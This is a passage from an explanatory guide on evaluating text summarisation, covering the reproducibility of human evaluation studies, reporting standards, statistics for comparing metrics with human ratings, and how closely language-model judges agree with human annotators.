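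For a study that mainly ranks systems, the design in the last row of the table is a good compromise. It divides 60 annotators into 20 groups of three. Each annotator judges four documents alone and one that the whole group shares. With five systems, the shared documents provide 100 summaries with three judgements each, enough for a rough estimate of agreement. The groups share no documents or annotators, so a permutation test on the 20 group averages is valid.

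### What ReproHum found when it tried to rerun studies

Power also affects how likely a result is to repeat. If a study has 50 per cent power, an exact rerun has only an even chance of producing a significant result, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence against the original finding. ReproHum, a project involving many university and industry labs, set out to rerun published human evaluations several times each and learn what makes them repeatable.

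The first obstacle to repeating studies was missing information. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe a search that found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded papers that were unsuitable, needed highly specialised participants or would cost over $2,000 in payments to repeat. Of the remaining 116, 33 concerned summarisation, more than any other task. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 116 gave enough public information for the study to be repeated, and 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

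The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. Only 39 per cent replied, and 20 supplied enough to continue. Many of the others had since changed university and had not kept the files. After further rounds of questions, the team had complete details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13 per cent of the 116.

They chose six experiments to rerun and found flaws in five. The problems included:

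- errors in the published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were;
- a number of items in the paper that did not match the files;
- a failed attempt to randomise the order of items;
- very unequal workloads in a study that reported equal ones;
- improvised attention checks for only some participants, with the earlier work of those who failed left in the data;
- results that relied on one preferred participant's answers instead of an average.

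Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but authors who reply and still have their files are probably more careful than average, so the rest of the field may be no better. The team abandoned its original plan to copy each study exactly. Instead, it decided to standardise and correct the experiments, have two labs run each one, and compare the two labs' results with each other.

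### How the results of reruns compared

Belz, Thomson and colleagues report the latest reruns in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (2025), and they expect this round to be the last in the series. To measure how much scores differ between studies, they use CV*, the standard deviation of a system's scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for the small number of studies. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. The table shows three summarisation studies, the last from the previous round, reported in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024).

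| Original study | Question and format | Annotators in each study | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | Informativeness, best and worst of four | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Gu and colleagues (2022) | Overall quality, ranking of two | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one rerun, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Informativeness, rating from 1 to 5 | 4 | 55.5 | 12 of 21 in one rerun, 18 of 21 in the other |

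In *ReproHum #0067-01*, Supryadi, Liu and Xiong (2025) reran Bai and colleagues' human evaluation of cross-lingual summaries, which are in a different language from the source. Bai and colleagues' new system scored 0.06 originally and 0.08 in the rerun, and the human-written summaries scored 0.26 and 0.25. No other human evaluation in the series has been reproduced so closely. Supryadi and colleagues found the overall conclusions largely consistent, but noted clear differences in the scores of some systems.

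Gu and colleagues compared two extractive systems, MemSum and NeuSum. MemSum had the better average rank in their study (1.38 against 1.57) and in Mille and Lorandi's rerun, *ReproHum #0729-04* (1.27 against 1.33), but NeuSum was slightly ahead in another rerun (1.46 against 1.49). Mille and Lorandi had to write some missing code and found low agreement between their annotators. NeuSum's lead of 0.03, in a study with four annotators and fewer than 70 comparisons, is too small to contradict the original result. Together, the reruns suggest that MemSum's advantage, if it is real, is smaller than Gu and colleagues reported.

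Feng and colleagues' annotators rated summaries of ten meetings. In the original study and the first of two reruns, annotators gave the human-written summaries 4.70 and 4.60, far above any system's score. In the second rerun, they gave them 2.40, below two of the systems. The systems' original scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the first rerun and 0.01 with those from the second. With four people and ten meetings, one unusual group of annotators can change the result completely.

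Judgements of factual accuracy did not repeat reliably either. August and colleagues (2022) had two people check machine-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors, and counted an error only when both found one. The three systems' error rates were 16, 33 and 67 per cent at first, but 57, 51 and 54 per cent when the evaluation was rerun, so the system that initially had the lowest error rate had the highest in the rerun.

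### Why some studies repeat better than others

Across 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues (2025) found that scores usually varied less when a study had more annotators. CV* was below 23 in all but one of the experiments with seven or more annotators. Scores also varied less with simple choices than with long scales, and less when annotators compared texts than when they rated them one at a time (average CV* of 16 against 23). These features often occur together, so 26 experiments cannot show which matters most.

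CV* can also make the same data look stable or unstable, depending on how the scores are expressed. If 95 per cent of claims are supported in one study and 97 per cent in another, CV* is about 2. If the researchers report the unsupported claims instead, 5 and 3 per cent, CV* is about 50. This may be why, in one study that asked people to count facts, CV* was 12 for supported facts and 85 for contradicted ones. In the MemSum comparison, where 1 is the best rank, reversing the scale so that 1 is the worst would lower the average CV* from 34 to about 24. Readers should therefore also look at the scores and the order of the systems.

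Differences in how annotators interpret the instructions can affect results more than chance does. In *With a Little Help from the Authors*, Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023) reran a test of software that highlights passages missing from a translation. The original annotators confirmed an omission in 36.3 per cent of cases, and the new ones in 14.2 per cent. The original annotators counted 107 omissions of trivial or obvious information as errors, while the new ones counted only seven. Without these trivial omissions, the figures would have been about 19 and 13 per cent. Annotators judging relevance must also decide whether leaving a minor detail out of a summary counts as an error.

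In one of the repeated experiments, people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, got the same order of systems as the original study, with similarly low agreement between raters (an alpha of 0.35, against 0.26 in the original). A second lab got a different order. According to Belz and Thomson, both labs recalculated the original scores from the raw answers, and neither could match the published figures.

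### What a study must report

To repeat a study, researchers need to know much more than the number of documents and the number of judgements per summary. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a long questionnaire by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, has questions about most of the details below.

| Detail | What researchers should provide |
|---|---|
| Material | How they sampled the documents, and the exact sources and summaries that annotators saw |
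| Question | The full instructions, definitions, examples and scale labels, and whether annotators saw the source or a reference |
| Interface | Working code or a snapshot of the software, and the order in which items appeared |
| Annotators | The total number, recruitment, language, expertise, training and pay |
| Allocation | Who judged which summaries, with an anonymous code for each annotator |
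| Exclusions | Every check, how many people failed it, and what happened to their earlier answers |
| Sample size | The smallest difference the study was meant to detect, and its expected power |
| Analysis | The raw judgements, the rule for combining them, the statistical test and the code |

The software needs as much care as the data. Plátek and colleagues could not install the original annotation interface until its authors sent a complete snapshot, because parts of it were no longer available. They also found that the analysis script dropped some annotations when a sentence had several highlighted passages. Correcting this added less than 4 per cent to the data, but nobody could have found the error without the code.

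Researchers should decide on the sample size and the analysis before collecting judgements. Dhar and colleagues list pilot studies and preregistration, a public record of the plan made in advance, among the remedies others have proposed. Reporting low power is also useful, because it shows that readers can conclude little from a non-significant result. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, gives a power of 0.33 in its datasheet for comparing its two best automatic measures.

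Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Authors can also believe they have described everything when their wording is still ambiguous. Belz and colleagues (2023) suggest asking someone outside the project to complete the datasheet from the paper and seeing where they get stuck.

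## Language models as aids to human raters and as substitutes

Researchers also use human ratings as the standard for checking automatic evaluation methods, from word-overlap scores like ROUGE to language models that judge a summary against its source. A method that matches human ratings closely enough can evaluate far more summaries than people could read. How closely it has to match them depends on what the researchers need it for.

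### Agreement on summaries and agreement on systems

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, distinguish two ways to correlate a judge's scores with human scores:

- System level: Average each system's scores over all the documents, then correlate the judge's averages with the human averages.
- Summary level: For each document, correlate the judge's scores for the different systems' summaries with the human scores, then average these correlations over the documents.

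On SummEval's relevance ratings, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 at the summary level.

Suppose three systems each summarise 100 articles. A judge accepts 90 per cent of the consistent summaries, but also half of the inconsistent ones.

| System | Consistent summaries | Summaries the judge accepts | Summaries the judge mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 81 + 5 = 86 | 14 |
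| Y | 70 | 63 + 15 = 78 | 22 |
| Z | 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | 30 |

The judge ranks the systems correctly, with a system-level correlation of 1, but mislabels 66 of the 300 summaries and passes 45 of the 90 inconsistent ones. It would therefore be useful for choosing a system but not for filtering out bad summaries. It also shrinks the gaps between systems from 20 points to 8, which makes them harder to detect.

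The ranking is correct because the judge treats every system alike. If Z writes so fluently that the judge accepts 90 per cent of its inconsistent summaries, Z's total rises to 90 and it ranks first, although it is the worst system.

### Why the correlations are uncertain

A system-level correlation has one data point per system, so a correlation on SummEval has only 16. Deutsch and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much such correlations could vary, and compared resampling the systems, the documents, or both.

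They tested each method by splitting the systems and documents into random halves 1,000 times. They calculated a 95 per cent interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table shows how often it did for one automatic metric, QAEval, at the system level.

| What the bootstrap resamples | 2008 Text Analysis Conference | SummEval | A second set of CNN/DailyMail ratings |
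|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both systems and documents because it comes closest to 95 per cent coverage. That target is probably too high, because the second half's correlation is itself uncertain and even a well-calibrated interval would contain it only about 83 per cent of the time. By that standard, resampling both may give intervals that are too wide on the last two datasets. Resampling only documents still gives intervals that are much too narrow, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of systems.

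Deutsch and colleagues resampled both the systems and the input documents in SummEval, and found that the confidence interval for ROUGE-2's system-level correlation with human judgements (Kendall's tau) runs from −0.09 to 0.84. They calculate that ROUGE-2 could misorder anywhere from 9 to 54 per cent of pairs of systems. The interval is narrower on the Text Analysis Conference data, which has 58 systems, at 0.49 to 0.74.

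Deutsch and colleagues tested whether one metric correlates better with human judgments than another by using a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two metrics' scores. Swapping all of a system's scores together supports conclusions about new systems on the same documents, and swapping all of a document's scores together supports conclusions about new documents with the same systems. Researchers use metrics on both new systems and new documents, so Deutsch and colleagues recommend swapping each summary's scores separately, which is intended to support conclusions about both.

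This version was the best of three tests at detecting that ROUGE-1 was better than a weakened copy of itself that used only some of a summary's words. The experiment measured the tests' power but not their false positive rates. If a metric consistently favours one system, its scores for that system's summaries are not independent, and swapping them one at a time could make a difference look more certain than it is.

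### How closely models match people

Sood and colleagues compared a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, with their two annotators, who did not see the model's labels, on the 741 facts from meeting minutes. The model accepted about 79 per cent of facts as supported by the transcript, so an annotator who accepted everything would have seemed to agree with it in a random sample. The researchers therefore sampled roughly equal numbers of facts that the model had accepted and rejected.

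| Question | Kappa between annotators | Kappa between model and each annotator | Model wrongly accepts | Model wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the machine's minutes contain this fact from the reference? | 0.79 | 0.76 and 0.71 | 18 | 2 |
| Did the reference's writer record this fact? | 0.84 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 34 | 5 |
| Does the transcript support this fact? | 0.80 | 0.62 and 0.57 | 32 | 2 |

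The last two columns count facts on which the annotators agreed with each other but not with the model. In 87 to 94 per cent of these errors, the model accepted a fact that both annotators rejected. The sample could include at most 125 facts that the model had accepted as supported by the transcript, so both annotators rejected roughly a quarter of them.

Sood and colleagues conclude that the model's scores are upper bounds, but that comparisons between systems still hold because the model is equally lenient with all of them. The conclusion about comparisons is less secure, because they checked facts from only one system. Even equal leniency narrows the gaps between systems' scores, as it did for X, Y and Z, because a worse system has more false facts for the model to accept.

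Model judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model comparing answers to legal questions with official ones wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of all the answers it judged and wrongly accepted 0.9 per cent. It sometimes rejected answers that were correct but less specific than the official ones.

Newer models have come closer to people on some tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), which tests answers to questions about long documents, Qwen3.6-Plus reached a kappa of 0.88 with human labels for factual consistency, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. The annotators' alpha with each other was only 0.61. If a standard combines several people's answers, some of their individual errors cancel out, so a judge can agree with it more closely than the annotators agree with each other. The scores therefore don't show that the models were more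 accurate than people.

Results for news summaries are weaker. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two models' ratings of 320 SummEval summaries with the median expert ratings. On consistency, alpha was 0.64 for Gemma-3 and 0.53 for Qwen-3.5. On relevance, it was 0.48 and 0.52, respectively. On fluency, it was negative for both models, possibly because they were instructed to look for formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

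In their study of averaging bias, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator check 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 per cent of the sentences, depending on the collection, and the weakest of their five models disagreed on up to 29 per cent.

People and models can agree better about which summaries are best overall. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had the five models in their study judge the same kinds of summaries as their Prolific annotators, and excluded each model's judgements of its own summaries. The models ranked the human-written summary above a given model's summary 70 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 90 per cent for people. The models covered 11,499 sources, compared with 1,820 for people. The similar rates support the general preference for human writing, but they don't show that the models' ratings of individual summaries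 were accurate.

### Models that suggest and people who decide

Models can also suggest errors and leave the final decision to people, as in *STORYSUMM*, where the suggestions both helped and misled annotators.

Researchers can instead have people correct a model's labels. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReFEree* for machine-written summaries of computer code. Three language models voted on a candidate label for each sentence and a rating for each summary, and three people with programming experience then edited them. A candidate stayed the same if at least two people kept it and changed if at least two chose the same replacement. If all three chose different ratings for a summary, they discussed it.

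Alpha was 0.74 for whole summaries and averaged 0.84 for sentences. These figures are not comparable with those from annotators who start with a blank form, because annotators who all keep the suggested label agree perfectly, whether or not they checked it.

Deference can also undo much of the benefit of having three annotators. Suppose an annotator who checks a wrong label corrects it 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If all three check every label, at least two of them will correct a wrong one 90 per cent of the time. If each accepts 40 per cent of the labels without checking, the figure falls to 47 per cent, so most of the model's errors remain.

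Sood and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model to split the minutes into facts but hiding its verdicts from the annotators. The annotators did not have to split the minutes themselves, but they could not judge facts that the model had failed to extract. Researchers who want to show the model's suggestions can ask annotators to answer first, then record any changes they make after seeing the suggestions. They can also include some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many of these the annotators accept.

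### A test for replacing an annotator

A correlation or kappa doesn't tell researchers whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding. It requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. In a tie, both get credit.
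2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because human work costs more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
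5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three annotators rate a summary 3, 4 and 5, and the model rates it 4. If we leave out the first annotator, the remaining ratings are 4 and 5. The model's 4 is closer to them than the first annotator's 3, so the model wins. If we leave out the second annotator, the result is a tie because that annotator and the model both gave a 4.

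The allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose that over 100 items the model is closer than one expert on 40, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 30. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.70 and the expert's is 0.60. Without an allowance, the difference is not significant (t is about 1.2). With an allowance of 0.2, it is clearly significant (t is about 3.6). Given enough items, even a model that is slightly worse than the annotators can pass. This is intentional, because the rule is meant to balance accuracy against cost.

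When Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on SummEval without giving them examples, none passed on the four properties combined. On individual properties, most passed on relevance and coherence but failed on consistency and fluency. The comparison can also favour a model whose ratings correlate weakly with people's. Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.12 but the highest average share in step 2, at 0.62, while GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and a share of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. When most summaries get a 5, a judge that rarely gives anything else will usually be close to the annotators.

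The test requires the same people to judge all the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most a tenth. Alpha among people was 0.60 on SummEval, so it may fall by at most 0.04. Replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54, so GPT-5.6 Terra failed.

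Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 per cent). The figure rises to 47 per cent if each model uses its best prompt, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha among human raters is below 0.2, because even a model that answers at random can pass when the raters barely agree.

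Passing this version of the test supports replacing one of three annotators, which is a weaker claim than replacing all three. A model that judges every summary is like a single annotator who does the whole study, so collecting more summaries will not cancel its biases.

### Correcting many model judgements with a few human ones

Researchers can use a biased judge without replacing people if they measure its error on a random sample and subtract it. This is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

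judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small set.

Suppose a language model judge accepts 91 per cent of 2,000 summaries. Of 200 others, it accepts 182 and human raters accept 160, so its acceptance rate is 11 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 91 − 11, or 80 per cent. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that both sets are random samples of the same kind of summary.

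The judge's accuracy affects only the precision of the estimate. Its variance is roughly

p(1 − p)/n + variance of the judge's errors/m,

where p is the share of summaries that the judge accepts, n is the size of the large set and m is the size of the small one. The table applies this formula when 80 per cent of the summaries are truly consistent.

| Method | Wrongly accepted, share of all summaries | Wrongly rejected, share of all summaries | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision |
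|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | – | – | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| With the lenient judge above | 13% | 2% | ±5.3 points | About 220 |
| With a more accurate judge | 4% | 1% | ±3.5 points | About 510 |

The lenient judge's 2,000 verdicts improve the estimate's precision only about as much as 20 extra human labels would, while the more accurate judge's verdicts improve it about as much as 300 would. A judge slightly worse than the lenient one would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

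Researchers comparing systems need human labels for each one so that they can also remove any bias the judge has towards particular systems. The correction brings the estimate into line with the labels the annotators would have given to all the summaries, so if the annotators overlook half the errors, the corrected estimate will leave out those errors too.

### Whether people should still set the standard

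One argument for using model judgements as the standard is that the available human raters are often worse. Mechanical Turk workers, for example, passed nearly all of *STORYSUMM*'s faulty summaries. Some crowd workers secretly use language models anyway. A human standard can also penalise a model judge for detecting errors that people missed, such as the unsupported sentences that Zhang and colleagues' models caught.

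The main argument against substituting models for human raters is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Ten judges with that correlation are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the judges came from different companies. If the majority vote of such models became the standard, their shared errors would count as correct answers, and a new model that made the same errors would score well.

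Human judgements used as the standard have the same weakness. Omar and colleagues point out that a model that repeats people's errors will agree with them. But people and models do not miss all the same things, so checking where they disagree can reveal errors on both sides, including errors that a vote among models would not reveal because the models share them.

Models may therefore already be better than many crowd workers at judging individual statements, but that does not make them a sufficient standard. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes. Researchers could build this set by having experts re-examine every case where people and models disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. They could also add summaries with planted errors, because the right answer then does not depend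 on anyone's judgement.
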